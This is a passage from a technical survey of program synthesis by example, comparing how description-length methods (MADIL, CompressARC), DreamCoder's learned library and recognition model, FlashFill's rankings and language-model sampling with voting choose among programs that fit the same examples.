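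Later gains came with a larger vocabulary. The 2023 version added functions for symmetry, scaling, tiling and colour counts, and MADIL added patterns for collections of objects and for grids divided into subgrids. MADIL also replaced the purely greedy search with one that can undo a wrong step, although the greedy path alone found 54 of the 69 evaluation models that fit all their examples. The ones that also passed the test averaged 15 elements, and the largest had 46. Brute-force methods rarely get beyond chains of three or four operations, so description length is a useful guide for searching a large space of models.

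It is less clear that description length matters more than vocabulary. Icecuber, who won a 2020 contest, wrote 142 grid operations by hand and searched short combinations of them by brute force. When Ferré reran that program, it solved 117 of the public evaluation puzzles. MADIL solved 59, including 43 that Icecuber's program also solved.

### When a short model is the wrong one

Ferré reports how often a model that fits every example of a puzzle also passes its test. In the 2023 results, 94 of 102 such models passed on the training puzzles, but only 23 of 32 passed on the evaluation puzzles, which the designer had not studied. With MADIL, 57 of 69 passed on the evaluation puzzles. The failure rates on the evaluation puzzles were therefore about 28% in 2023 and 17% with MADIL.

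Even these figures slightly overstate the system's ability, because a model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. In one 2021 success, the model relied on a correlation that the puzzle's creator probably did not intend. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick the only symmetrical object of three. The learned model specified only that the output was one of the input objects, and it succeeded because the rules then allowed three attempts.

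The failures have several causes. An early version set a height equal to some object's position because the two numbers happened to match in the examples, but the intended rule was another height minus a constant. Other models treated an irregular shape as a full rectangle, or performed an operation once where the test required it several times. In that last case, the shorter rule explains all the examples, so the error resembles choosing "last" over "largest" when the example lists are sorted.

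Some errors arise because the code measures the length of a joint description of inputs and outputs, although the task is to predict an output from an input. The 12-row rule shortens the joint description but doesn't help with prediction. In 2023, Ferré therefore added a *pruning* phase, which removes details from the input model as long as the predictions on the examples stay correct. This phase treats the input grid as given, so it adds nothing to the description length. For puzzle b94a9452, pruning removes the requirements that the background be black and the rectangles solid. Without pruning, 91 of 102 training models passed the test, compared with 94 of 102 with it. The small difference suggests that most of the accidental details were harmless, at least on ARC's tests.

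MADIL also discards models that cannot parse the test input. This is legitimate because the solver can see that grid, which provides information that the example pairs lack. In an experiment on 71 evaluation puzzles that at least one recent version had solved, turning off both this check and pruning lost 6 of them.

The same experiment tested how much weight the data should have. Ferré multiplies the description length of the data by a factor α, as though the system had seen each example α times. He set α to 10 in the earlier versions and to 100 in MADIL. At α = 1, which is the plain two-part code, MADIL no longer solved 6 of the 71 puzzles, while at α = 10 it still solved them all. With only three examples, a sensible rule can be too long to be chosen under the plain code, as happened with "largest". The weighting fixes this, but the best-performing version therefore does not return the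 shortest description in the ordinary sense.

Ferré also examined 21 training puzzles for which MADIL's model fitted the examples but failed the test, mainly because of what he calls spurious expressions, which compensate for a wrong reading of the grid. He considers them so contrived that MDL should have penalised them heavily, and suggests revising the lengths of expressions and the weight α. This is sensible engineering, but it reverses the order of reasoning in the argument for short programs, because the designer first recognises that a rule is contrived and then changes the encoding to make it long.

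### CompressARC: a network trained on one puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, replace the search for a model with gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Their system, CompressARC, has about 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values for each puzzle and uses only that puzzle's example pairs and test input. The goal is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything allowed in place of the missing output. If the shortest program captures the rule, it should print the right output.

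The program has a fixed form:

1. It draws an array of random numbers, z, from a standard normal distribution.
2. A neural network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid.
3. The program draws the colours from those probabilities.

A starting number called a seed determines a computer's random numbers. With the right seeds, the program prints every known grid exactly, and its length depends on how many bits those seeds take up. Finding the seeds would take far too long, so CompressARC calculates their expected length instead.

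Suppose that the network needs one of the numbers in z to come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, rather than from the standard one. The expected cost is about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), divided by ln 2 to give bits.

A number that remains pure noise (μ = 0, σ = 1) takes no bits, while fixing a number near 1 with σ = 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. The second seed has to produce the correct colours. If the network assigns probability p to a cell's true colour, that cell takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. The sum over all known cells is the *cross-entropy*. The training loss combines the KL term with the cross-entropy, so it corresponds to L(H) + L(D|H) if z is treated as the hypothesis. The cells of the missing output add nothing to the loss, and the network fills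 them in as a by-product.

Training takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle. The system collects the network's answers during training and submits roughly the two most frequent. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. With 1,000 guesses instead of two, it would have scored 33.75% on the evaluation puzzles, so for many puzzles the network produced the right grid but the system did not submit it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that it scored 4% on the harder second edition and gave the work third place among that year's papers. The best language models score about 98% on the first edition, according to results that the ARC Prize Foundation published in July 2026 in *Claude Opus 5*.

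One training puzzle shows what the compressed description contains. Light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes, and the solver has to colour the middle box magenta and each side box according to its direction from the centre. The corners stay black. After 50 steps the network copied the light blue lines, and after 350 it had most of the boxes right. By the end, 14 of the 18 arrays that make up z carried no information. The other four held information such as the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs, one of these four also lost its information, and the network then usually failed to find the answer. This is a fault of the optimisation, because gradient descent does not seem able to restore an array once it carries no information.

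### What the architecture makes cheap

The table of colours and directions was easy to store because Liao and Gu had built an array with exactly those two dimensions. Such an array works much like a dedicated symbol for "largest" in the list language. The rest of the architecture also favours some rules over others. The network treats all colours except black alike, and does the same for all orientations and all orders of the examples. If a rule singles out one colour or direction, z has to encode that choice, which takes extra bits. Special layers shift a grid by one cell, or carry a value along a row, column or diagonal.

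The puzzles that CompressARC can solve closely match these provisions. It can crop, fill in missing regions, connect dots with lines and move shapes short distances. It cannot count, and it cannot rotate shapes, reflect them, move them far or tell whether a shape is connected. Liao and Gu believe that specific abilities come from specific layers they designed for the purpose. They did not train CompressARC on the public training puzzles, but they used those puzzles to improve its design, so the design reflects some knowledge of ARC.

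Their defence is that the architecture appears only once in a program that prints every puzzle, while the seeds recur for each puzzle, so a more elaborate architecture is worth its length if it shortens enough seeds. This argument is fair in principle, but it leaves out the network's weights, which are different for each puzzle. Written as 32-bit numbers, 76,000 weights take about 2.4 million bits, while eight grids of the maximum size take about 24,000 bits when written out cell by cell. A program that included the weights in this form would be about a hundred times longer than the lookup table it is supposed to beat.

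Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless" and expect that compressing the weights could improve the results. Good compression might reduce the 2.4 million bits considerably, but until someone measures how many remain, the loss is only part of a description length. They also found that weighting the cross-entropy more heavily than the KL term helped, which is the same kind of adjustment as Ferré's α.

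CompressARC was compared with a U-Net, a standard image network, that was also trained only on the target puzzle. The U-Net solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. It lacked both CompressARC's special layers and its description-length loss, so either could account for the difference. Running CompressARC's own network without the KL term would better show how much the description-length loss contributes.

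The evidence for Ferré's system is better, and it indicates that both factors matter. Description length lets the system find large models quickly and can sometimes make up for a missing concept. But it can only rank models that the language can express, using lengths that a person chose and adjusted after looking at training puzzles. Ferré names learning MADIL's basic patterns and functions from a collection of puzzles as an important problem for future research. This would make the system less dependent on its designer.

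## DreamCoder's learned library and recognition model

Ferré hoped for a system that learns its basic functions from a collection of puzzles, and DreamCoder does roughly this for other kinds of task. Ellis, Wong and colleagues tested it in *DreamCoder* (2020) on problems such as list processing, text editing and drawing, usually training it on 100 to 200 tasks of one kind at a time. As DreamCoder solves these tasks, it builds a library of named functions. It also trains a recognition model, a neural network that uses a task's examples to predict which programs are likely to solve it. Ellis, Morales and colleagues had already combined a library and a recognition model in a predecessor, EC², described in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*.

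DreamCoder's library fixes the prior probability of every program, which the system uses to rank the programs it has found that fit the examples. The recognition model sets the order in which the system tries programs, so it affects which ones the system finds.

### The three phases

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. In the formulas below, X is the collection of training tasks, x is one task with all its examples, ρ is a program and L is the library. (The programs in this section write the input list as "list", because x now stands for a whole task.)

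In the *wake* phase, the system looks for the best program for each task:

ρₓ = the ρ that maximises P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L].

When a task consists of input-output examples, P[x|ρ] is 1 for a consistent program and 0 for any other. The score of a consistent program is therefore its prior, P[ρ|L], which is a product of function probabilities. This score is proportional to P[ρ|x,L], the probability of the program given the task.

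In the *abstraction* phase, the system keeps the solutions and changes the library:

L = the L that maximises P[L] × ∏ₓ max P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L].

The product runs over all tasks in X, and the maximum runs over all refactorings of the solution ρₓ, where a refactoring ρ is a rewritten program that computes the same function. P[L] is smaller for libraries with longer definitions. This phase therefore searches for the library that minimises the total length, in bits, of the library and all the solutions written with it.

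Refactoring matters because two solutions can share a structure that their code does not show. In one of the paper's examples, one program doubles every element of a list and another subtracts one from every element. Both use only basic recursion, and their code has little of substance in common. After rewriting, each becomes the same loop applied to a different small function. DreamCoder adds that loop, which programmers call "map", to its library. Each program has about 10¹⁴ possible refactorings, even though the system considers only those within three rewriting steps. It stores them in a graph of about a million nodes, much as FlashFill stores its huge sets of programs.

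In the *dreaming* phase, the system trains the recognition model Q:

Q(ρ|x) ≈ P[ρ|x,L].

Half of the training data are *replays*, which pair training tasks with the solutions the system found for them. The other half are *fantasies*. To make one, DreamCoder assembles a random program from the library, runs it on inputs from the training tasks, and treats the resulting input-output pairs as a new task. DreamCoder can generate an unlimited number of fantasies, which matters because a hundred tasks are too few to train a large network.

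### How a learned function changes the prior

In the eight-symbol list language, "last" takes 6 bits and "largest" takes 27. If training tasks with unsorted lists are added, "largest" fits them and "last" does not. Defining "largest" as a library function adds a ninth symbol to the language, so each symbol takes 3.17 bits instead of 3, and each use of the function takes 6.3 bits. If the 27-bit definition is counted only once, adding the function raises the total from 27 bits to 33.3 with one such task, but lowers it from 54 bits to 39.7 with two. Two tasks are therefore enough to justify the function, unless the solutions to all the other tasks contain more than 84 symbols in total, because each of those symbols now takes 0.17 bits more.

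DreamCoder also fits a probability to each library function according to how often the solutions use it. Suppose these probabilities come out as 0.24 for "largest", 0.04 for "last" and 0.3 for "list":

| Program | Prior probability | Length | Output on [5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest(list) | 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 | 3.8 bits | 5 |
| last(list) | 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 | 6.4 bits | 3 |

If the new task is [2, 7] → 7 and [1, 4, 9] → 9, "last" and "largest" both still have a likelihood of 1. The prior now favours "largest" by a factor of six, or about 2.6 bits, whereas the original language favoured "last" by 21 bits. The answer on [5, 3] has changed from 3 to 5 entirely because of other tasks, as the user has given no new example.

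These odds are a numerical version of Goodman's entrenchment. Six to one is easier to defend than the original language's two million to one because it reflects a count of solved tasks instead of a designer's choice of symbols, but it is reliable only if the new task resembles the old ones. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also titled *DreamCoder*, require the training tasks to form a consistent domain, in which the same functions are useful for easy and hard problems. Favoring "largest" could be reasonable after training on tasks about record temperatures, but it would produce the wrong program for a user who wants the latest entry in a log.

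The library also makes programs easier to find. Ellis and colleagues ran a baseline that tested up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours, or about 4,600 a second. At that speed, a search in order of prior probability could take eight hours to reach the 27-bit version of "largest". With the learned library, largest(list) has a probability of 0.072, so it must be among the first 13 programs, because at most 13 can have a probability that high.

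In one run on list tasks, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list. It used this to build "largest element", used that to build "nth largest element", and then sorted lists by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls when written with the learned library and 32 when written with the starting functions. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find the longer version.

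### What the recognition model can decide

Q does not appear in the score P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L]. During the wake phase, DreamCoder tries programs in decreasing order of Q(ρ|x) until time runs out, discards the inconsistent ones and ranks the rest by the score. If the search could continue until no untried program could beat the best one found, a different Q would change only how long that took. (This assumes that Q gives every program some probability above zero.)

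When search time is limited, Q determines which programs the system scores. Suppose Q ranks last(list) 20th and largest(list) 500th, and the search stops after 100 programs. DreamCoder returns last(list), even though largest(list) would have scored six times higher. With the same library and examples, a search of 500 programs would have returned largest(list).

A real search covers far more than 100 programs. At 4,600 programs a second, it can cover about 2.8 million in ten minutes, so it would almost always score a program as short as largest(list). A longer program may be millions of places down the list, and the search may run out of time before reaching it. The search therefore returns the best program only among those that Q ranked early enough to be scored.

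The form of Q keeps the search fast. The network runs once per task and produces a table with the probability of each function, given the function directly above it in the program and the argument position it fills. For example, the table can make zero very unlikely as an argument of addition but leave it likely elsewhere. The search then looks up probabilities in this table instead of running the network at every step.

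Ellis and colleagues also changed what the network learns to predict. A standard method would train Q to match the whole distribution P[ρ|x,L]. DreamCoder trains it to put all its probability on the single program with the highest score. The purpose is to stop the search from wasting time on different ways of writing the same function, such as n, n + 0 and n + 0 + 0. Ellis and colleagues prove that any network which fully optimises this objective chooses one form and drops its equivalents. They then tested the idea on programs made of 0, 1 and addition, with 500 sampled programs for each version of Q:

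| Training target | Context that Q uses | Programs that add zero | Additions grouped to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | None | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Whole distribution | Function above | 31.9% | 55.8% |
| Best program only | None | 0.5% | 48.6% |
| Best program only | Function above | 2.5% | 97.9% |

Only the last version both avoids adding zero and settles on one way of grouping. The version in the third row learned never to use 0, even as a complete program. A guidance model can therefore make a correct program practically impossible to find even when the program scores well under the library.

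The same training also affects programs that are not equivalent. The objective treats the consistent program with the highest prior as the best one, whether or not the other consistent programs compute the same function. If "largest" and "last" were the only consistent programs, a network trained on the whole distribution would ideally give them probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7, while a network trained only on the best program would ideally give them 1 and 0. Q therefore learns to favor the program with the highest prior more strongly than the library's prior does, and the search reaches the second-ranked program later than it otherwise would.

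Fantasies do not correct this, because their inputs come from the training tasks. If every training list were ascending, a random program that returned the last element would produce the same examples as one that returned the largest. The system would then label both fantasies with whichever program had the higher probability under the library.

### How early choices shape later libraries

DreamCoder keeps the highest-scoring programs it has found for each task, up to five. Ellis and colleagues call this set a *beam*. The abstraction phase adds up the contributions of all programs in the beam, which makes it more conservative than the simplified formula above.

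To see why, consider 24 solved tasks that only "largest" fits, 4 that only "last" fits, and 30 that contain nothing but ascending lists. If both programs are in the beam for each of the 30 ambiguous tasks, these tasks are evidence only for the sum of the two functions' probabilities. The ratio between the functions stays at 24 to 4, so the unambiguous tasks settle the preference. If the search stopped before it reached "largest" on the ambiguous tasks, their beams contain only "last", and all 30 count as uses of that function. The ratio becomes 24 to 34, which favours "last". (This leaves out a mild smoothing term that DreamCoder applies to the probabilities.)

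A limit on search time has now biased the library. This bias affects every later task, even those on which the search has plenty of time, and it affects the next recognition model through the fantasies used to train it. A later search can still correct the mistake by finding "largest" and adding it to the beam, but the new prior makes this harder.

The beam can also lose a rival without any time limit. In the original eight-symbol language, there are at least five ways to write "last" in 15 bits or less:

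- last(list)
- fold(list, 0, b)
- fold(list, last(list), a)
- fold(list, last(list), b)
- fold(list, 0, last(list))

Because "largest" takes 27 bits, these five programs would fill the beam and exclude it. This is another reason to train Q to drop equivalent programs, since duplicates that the search never generates cannot take up places in the beam.

Some evidence suggests that the course of learning matters in practice. Wong and colleagues repeated their experiments with the training tasks in different random orders. On a set of 111 drawing tasks, DreamCoder's best run solved 49.6% and its average run 42.6%. When they added written task descriptions to the recognition model, the best run reached 92.8%, but the average was only 52.9%. Ellis and colleagues found a smaller spread when DreamCoder learned 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data. The best of five runs solved 93.3%,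 and the average was 84.3%. These results show that runs with the same starting functions and tasks can differ widely in how many tasks they solve, but they do not show directly that two runs chose different rules for the same examples.

### What the experiments measured

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder with either library learning or the recognition model removed. In drawing and in building towers of blocks, neither reduced version solved more than 60% of the held-out tasks, while the full system solved nearly all of them. In text editing, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 competition problems before learning and 79.6% after, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40.

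Wong and colleagues' experiments separate the two parts more clearly, because they also searched with DreamCoder's finished library and no network:

| What the search used | Drawing (111 tasks) | Questions about scenes (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting functions | 0% | 27.8% |
| DreamCoder's library | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| DreamCoder's library and recognition model | 49.6% | 67.8% |

On 500 string-editing tasks, DreamCoder solved 27.2% with the library alone and 33.4% with both the library and the recognition model. Most of the gain at test time therefore comes from the library. But the recognition model also contributed to that library, because it helped find the solutions from which DreamCoder built it. Ellis and colleagues observed that runs with a recognition model produced deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, and that library depth had a correlation of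 0.79 with the number of tasks solved.

These percentages are weak evidence of whether the chosen program was the intended one. "Held-out" means the system had not trained on the task, not that the researchers kept back some of its inputs. Ellis and colleagues give a program for a list task a likelihood of 1 if it produces the right outputs on the observed inputs, so a program that fits all the examples by the wrong rule counts as a solution.

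Each list task has 15 examples, far more than an ARC puzzle or a typical FlashFill request, which offers some protection. A few unsorted lists among them would rule out "last" or "largest". The guarantee from PAC learning also applies to a learned prior on held-out tasks, because DreamCoder fixes the library before it sees their examples. However, the guarantee is weak with only 15 examples. For a 3.8-bit program that fits 15 randomly drawn examples, the bound on the error is 38% at the 95% confidence level used earlier.

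One domain does test predictions on new data. DreamCoder receives five strings from a column of a web table and infers a program that generates strings at random. The researchers then measure how much probability the program assigns to other strings from the same column. They also show what the reduced systems infer from the same five strings, using a table of strings that each inferred program generated.

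| The five strings | Full system | Without library learning | Without recognition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices such as `$5.70` and `$3.40` | `$2.40`, `$3.30` | `$5=50`, `$7#40` | `$.0`, `$873.30` |
| US phone numbers with the area code in brackets | `(099) 242-2029` | `?773) 726-6866` | `z40192) 51(8` |

All of these programs can generate the five original strings, but they differ in which other strings they allow. The price program accepts any character in place of the decimal point when DreamCoder runs without library learning, and any number of digits when it runs without the recognition model. The comparison is direct evidence that library learning and the recognition model change which rule DreamCoder infers, as well as how quickly it finds one. It does not isolate the effect of search order, because the system without a recognition model also learned a different library.

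Even the full system sometimes infers a rule that is too loose. From strings such as `-00:16:05.9` and `-00:19:52.9`, it inferred a program that generates `-00:93:53.2` and occasionally `-00:23=43.3`. If the strings are times, the first output has an impossible number of minutes, and the second has an equals sign where a colon belongs. The five example strings did not rule out either output, and the library had no function for clock times.

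### Using natural language or the network to choose the library

DreamCoder builds its library from solutions it has already found, so the library can preserve accidental features of the training tasks, such as the fixed side length of 3 in the polygon function. Wong and colleagues addressed this problem with LAPS, a version that also uses written descriptions of the training tasks. LAPS learns how likely each word is to accompany each library function, and it favours libraries whose functions correspond to single words. If descriptions mention a "six gon" and a "nine gon", a general polygon function fits the language better than one that can draw only a certain size.

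The descriptions also enter the score of a program, which becomes

P[x|ρ] × P[d|ρ,L] × P[ρ|L],

where d is the description. Return to the learned library that favours "largest" by 2.6 bits, and imagine that the user describes the task with the word "final". If this word is 50 times as likely to accompany "last" as "largest", the description favours "last" by 5.6 bits. The total then favours "last" by about 3 bits. Unlike further ascending lists, the description provides information that distinguishes the two programs.

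LAPS still outperformed DreamCoder when it received only examples, with no descriptions, at test time. Its best library and network solved 91.0% of the drawing tasks, compared with DreamCoder's 49.6%, and 52.4% of the string tasks, compared with 33.4%. Most of these gains came from training descriptions that the researchers had generated with templates. When people wrote the descriptions for both training and testing, LAPS solved 58.6% of the drawing tasks, down from 98.2% with template descriptions. On the scene tasks, human descriptions worked as well as templates. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how consistently people use words for the relevant functions.

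In *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2024) use the recognition model to choose library functions directly. They point out that in DreamCoder the model influences the library only through the solutions it helps to find. Other successors, such as Stitch and Babble, improved the search for candidate functions but kept DreamCoder's compression rule for choosing among them.

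Their main method estimates how much easier a solution would become for Q if it could use a fragment f for free:

benefit = n × log Q(f) / log Q(ρ),

where n is the number of times f occurs in the program ρ. If the whole program costs 16 bits under Q and contains one 12-bit copy of the fragment, the benefit is 12/16, or 0.75. The method averages this benefit over tasks and solutions, giving more weight to fragments and programs that Q considers likely. If Q has no preferences at all, the calculation favours large fragments that occur often, much as compression does.

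Palmarini and colleagues changed only this step of DreamCoder and compared the two systems over ten cycles. Their version's largest lead was 13.25% on held-out list tasks and more than 17% in most other domains, though text editing showed no clear difference. The gap narrowed in later cycles. They conclude that the method helps most when there are few solutions to learn from, which fits the idea that Q contains useful knowledge, gained from fantasies, that is missing from the solutions. They ran each system only three times, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

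The change also means that Q affects how programs are scored, not just how they are found. A function that Q favours can enter the library, where it gets a short name and raises the prior of every program that uses it, so Q would affect which consistent program scores highest even if the search had unlimited time. Half of Q's training data also consist of programs drawn from the current library, so an accidental bias in one library could pass through Q into the next. The tests would detect this if it reduced the number of solved tasks, but not if the system solved the same tasks with unintended rules.

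## When the order of search or the sampling model makes the choice

DreamCoder uses its recognition model to decide which programs to try, and its library to rank the ones it finds that fit the examples. Many other systems have no separate ranking step and either return the first program that fits or sample many programs from a language model and keep one that fits. In these systems, the model that guides the search or generates the programs affects which program the user gets, as well as how quickly the system finds it.

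### Returning the first consistent program

*Textual Features for Programming by Example* (Menon, Tamuz and colleagues, 2012) describes an early system of this kind for text processing. In its main example, a user has a list of Oscar winners with some repeated names and wants each name once, followed by the number of times it occurs. The example input has duplicate lines but the example output has none, which suggests that the program uses a function that removes duplicates. The output also has numbers and brackets that the input lacks, which suggests counting and adding fixed text.

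The system uses about 100 *clues* to pick up such hints. Each clue checks the example for a feature and, if the feature is present, suggests certain functions or constants. The system learns a weight for each clue from training tasks. The probability of using a function at a given point in the program is proportional to the product of the weights of the clues that suggest it, and the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The system tries programs in decreasing order of probability and returns the first one that reproduces the example.

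In the list task, one clue might check whether the output is the last element of the input, and another whether it is the largest. Both apply to [2, 7] → 7, so the example favours neither rule. If the learned weights are 3 for "last" and 1 for "largest", and there are no other candidates, the rules have probabilities of 75% and 25%. But the search order ranks all the consistent programs, so the system tries "last" first and returns it every time, without reaching "largest".

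Menon and colleagues tested the system on 280 tasks, each with one example pair and one pair for evaluation. They compared it with a baseline that tried smaller programs first. The baseline used the same clues to narrow down the functions but gave the remaining functions equal weights. The first program it finds that fits the example is the smallest such program, so the experiment compares a learned ranking with a ranking by size.

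They counted two kinds of failure separately. In a *timeout error*, the search does not find the right program in the time allowed. In a *ranking error*, another program that also fits the example ranks above the right one. With learned weights, the system needed about a hundredth of the baseline's time limit to reach the same rate of timeout errors. With a limit of 16 seconds, it was almost 40 times faster. It also made fewer ranking errors on average, but the difference was smaller.

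One reason for the small difference is that the baseline found few programs, so it had few chances to rank them wrongly. The researchers counted ranking errors only on tasks that did not time out, and the baseline probably timed out on many of the harder ones. The difference may therefore understate the benefit of the learned order.

As in DreamCoder, training can also reinforce an early preference. Menon and colleagues' system labelled its own training tasks instead of relying on programs written by hand. Among the programs that fitted both of a task's input-output pairs, it chose the one that was most probable under its current weights, and then it learned new weights from these labels.

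### Ranking by a learned score

FlashFill does not depend on search order in this way, because its algorithm builds the whole set of consistent programs. It therefore needs a separate method for picking one. The earlier method was a hand-made ranking based on Occam's razor. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) developed a ranking learned from past tasks. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. One example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

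Their cases show why program size is a poor guide here. A user who wants to add a title to a column of names gives the example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". The M must be fixed text, because it does not occur in "Roger". But the r in "Mr." could be fixed text, a copy of the name's last letter, or a copy of its first letter in lower case. A program that copies the first letter would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon". FlashFill finds more than ten million programs that fit this one example.

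In another task, "Mark Sipser" becomes "M.Sipser", where the M should be copied from the name. A ranking that always prefers fixed text for single letters gets this task wrong, and one that always prefers copying gets the "Mr." task wrong. Singh and Gulwani therefore weight several features, such as the length of the piece, whether the text next to it is fixed, whether it is a capital letter, and how often people use the pattern that locates it. Training adjusts the weights so that at least one correct program ranks above all the incorrect ones. The order among correct programs does not matter, because they all give the user the right output.

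This result is evidence against one hand-made measure of simplicity, but it does not rule out description length in general, since a system can also learn code lengths from past tasks, as DreamCoder does.

More basically, a ranking that looks only at a program's code can miss faults in what the program does. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) went beyond earlier rankings of this kind by also scoring a program's behaviour. Given "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca", PROSE, a Microsoft software library that grew out of FlashFill, learned to copy the r in "Dr." from the name, so it returned "Do. Oliver" for "Oliver". A learned ranking of program structure made the same error as PROSE's hand-made one. The faulty program copied the first letter of "Rebecca" twice, once for the title and once as part of the name, but programs that people want rarely copy overlapping pieces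 of the input. Penalising such overlaps was enough to move the faulty program down the ranking.

Their method also uses each program's outputs on rows where the user has not given an answer. Suppose the user's example adds a missing bracket to "[CPT-00350". The simplest program always appends a bracket, so it turns "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]". The learned score is higher for a program whose outputs all have the same format. This would not help choose between "last" and "largest", because both return a single number from each list.

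Ellis and Gulwani still use simplicity to decide which programs the learned model considers. They estimate that a real task can have around 10¹⁰⁰ consistent programs, and they select up to 10,000 of them with a hand-written score that favours short or simple programs. The learned model then gives each of these a weight, adds up the weights of programs with the same outputs, and returns the outputs with the largest total. In DreamCoder, the learned model determines which programs are considered, and simplicity is used to choose among them.

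### Sampling programs from a language model

A language model can generate programs in a general-purpose language such as Python. The system puts the examples in a prompt, samples many programs, runs each one and discards those that don't reproduce the examples.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the examples [2, 7] → 7 and [1, 4, 9] → 9. Of these, 60 reproduce both outputs: 45 return the last element and 15 return the largest. A system that picks one of the 60 at random will pick a "last" program 75% of the time. A system that runs all 60 on [5, 3] and takes a majority vote will answer 3, by 45 votes to 15. Neither method uses program length, so the results would be the same if every "last" program were ten times as long as every "largest" program.

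The proportions come from the model's training. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) started with a small set of problems, such as 50 tasks on lists or 200 drawings, and had a language model write many new programs and inputs in the same style. They ran the programs to get the outputs, as DreamCoder does for its fantasies, and trained a second model to predict each program from its inputs and outputs. If this training worked perfectly, the second model would write "last" and "largest" in the same proportions as they occur with those inputs and outputs in the generated data.

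The inputs can therefore count as evidence too. If the generated tasks for "largest" usually include an unsorted list, two ascending lists make "last" more likely. This inference is sensible when the user is careful, since a careful user who wanted the largest element would probably include an unsorted list. But if a careless user wants the largest element and supplies only ascending lists, the system becomes more confident in the wrong program.

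Li and Ellis choose at random among the programs that fit the examples. With their larger model, the chosen program passed every held-out test on 82% of a difficult set of text-editing problems. The model had written at least one such program for 88% of the problems, so the random choice picked a wrong program on about 7% of the problems for which a right one was available. FlashFill, run in Excel, solved 33% of the problems.

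The model did worse on tasks unlike its training data. A smaller model solved 76% of text-editing problems when its training data was built from other problems in the same collection, and 59% when the data came from an easier collection. These figures do not distinguish problems where the model never wrote a correct program from problems where it did but the system chose a wrong one that also fit the examples. Li and Ellis then had the model solve some problems from the harder collection and added its solutions to the training data, which raised its score by about ten percentage points.

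They also found that program length was a poor predictor of how many samples a problem needed, and that the probability the trained model gave to the program after seeing the examples was a much better one. Favoring probable programs can work better than favoring short ones. In one task, which was to expand abbreviations of American states, such as NY to New York, the model wrote a dictionary of state names. A shorter dictionary with only the states in the examples would also fit those examples, but it would fail on any other state.

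Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same approach for ARC in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They wrote Python solutions to 100 training puzzles, and later to 60 more, each with a description of the rule and a program that generates new input grids. Language models recombined these into hundreds of thousands of new puzzles, which the researchers used to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write programs.

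How the researchers made this training data also affects which rules the model tends to use. For example, ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the researchers removed generated puzzles whose rule did arithmetic on those numbers. A model trained on the remaining puzzles should rarely write a program that adds one to each colour number, even when that rule fits the examples. Higher-quality puzzles also improved results. The program-writing model solved 18.78% of evaluation puzzles when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, compared with 11.07% when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

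In these experiments, the system again picked at random from the programs consistent with the examples. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the consistent programs were false positives, which give the wrong output on the test input. This figure isn't directly comparable to MADIL's failure rate of 17% on the evaluation puzzles, because MADIL contributes one model per puzzle, while a language model may write hundreds of consistent programs for one puzzle and only a few for another. The puzzles with many consistent programs have the most influence on the 9%, and they are probably the easier ones.

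### Voting and second guesses

According to Li and colleagues, about half of this 9% came from puzzles on which most of the consistent programs gave the right output. A majority vote would have solved those puzzles, but on the others the wrong output would win. (The caption to their chart counts puzzles instead of programs. In about half of the puzzles with any false positives, most of the consistent programs were right.)

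In the list example, voting does better than a random pick if the model's prior favors the program most people want, and worse if it favors the other one. If people who give these two examples want "last" three times out of four, the model's proportions match what people want. A vote is then right 75% of the time, while a random pick is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. If people instead want "largest" three times out of four, the vote is right 25% of the time and the random pick 37.5%.

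Sampling more programs does not correct a bad prior. If each of 60 consistent programs independently has a 25% chance of being "largest", the "largest" rule wins a majority less than once in 100,000 attempts, and even less often with more samples. More samples do help when the right program is rare and no competing program fits the examples. For their largest runs, Li and colleagues switched to majority voting. They solved 30.5% of the evaluation puzzles with 10,000 samples per puzzle, and 38% with 20,000 samples and a larger training set.

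ARC allows two guesses per test grid, which makes a wrong preference less harmful. For the input [5, 3], a system that votes can submit both 3 and 5, so it is right whichever rule the person meant. Two independent random picks would include "largest" only 44% of the time. If there are three plausible outputs, the voting system still has to leave one out.

A vote can also give a different answer from a search that returns the single most probable program, even when both use the same guidance model. Suppose the 45 programs for "last" are nine different versions, each written five times, while the 15 programs for "largest" are all identical. "Last" still wins the vote by 45 to 15. But the program for "largest" is the most common single program, at 15% of all samples, compared with 5% for each version of "last". If these percentages are the model's true probabilities, a system that tries programs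 in order of probability would return "largest".

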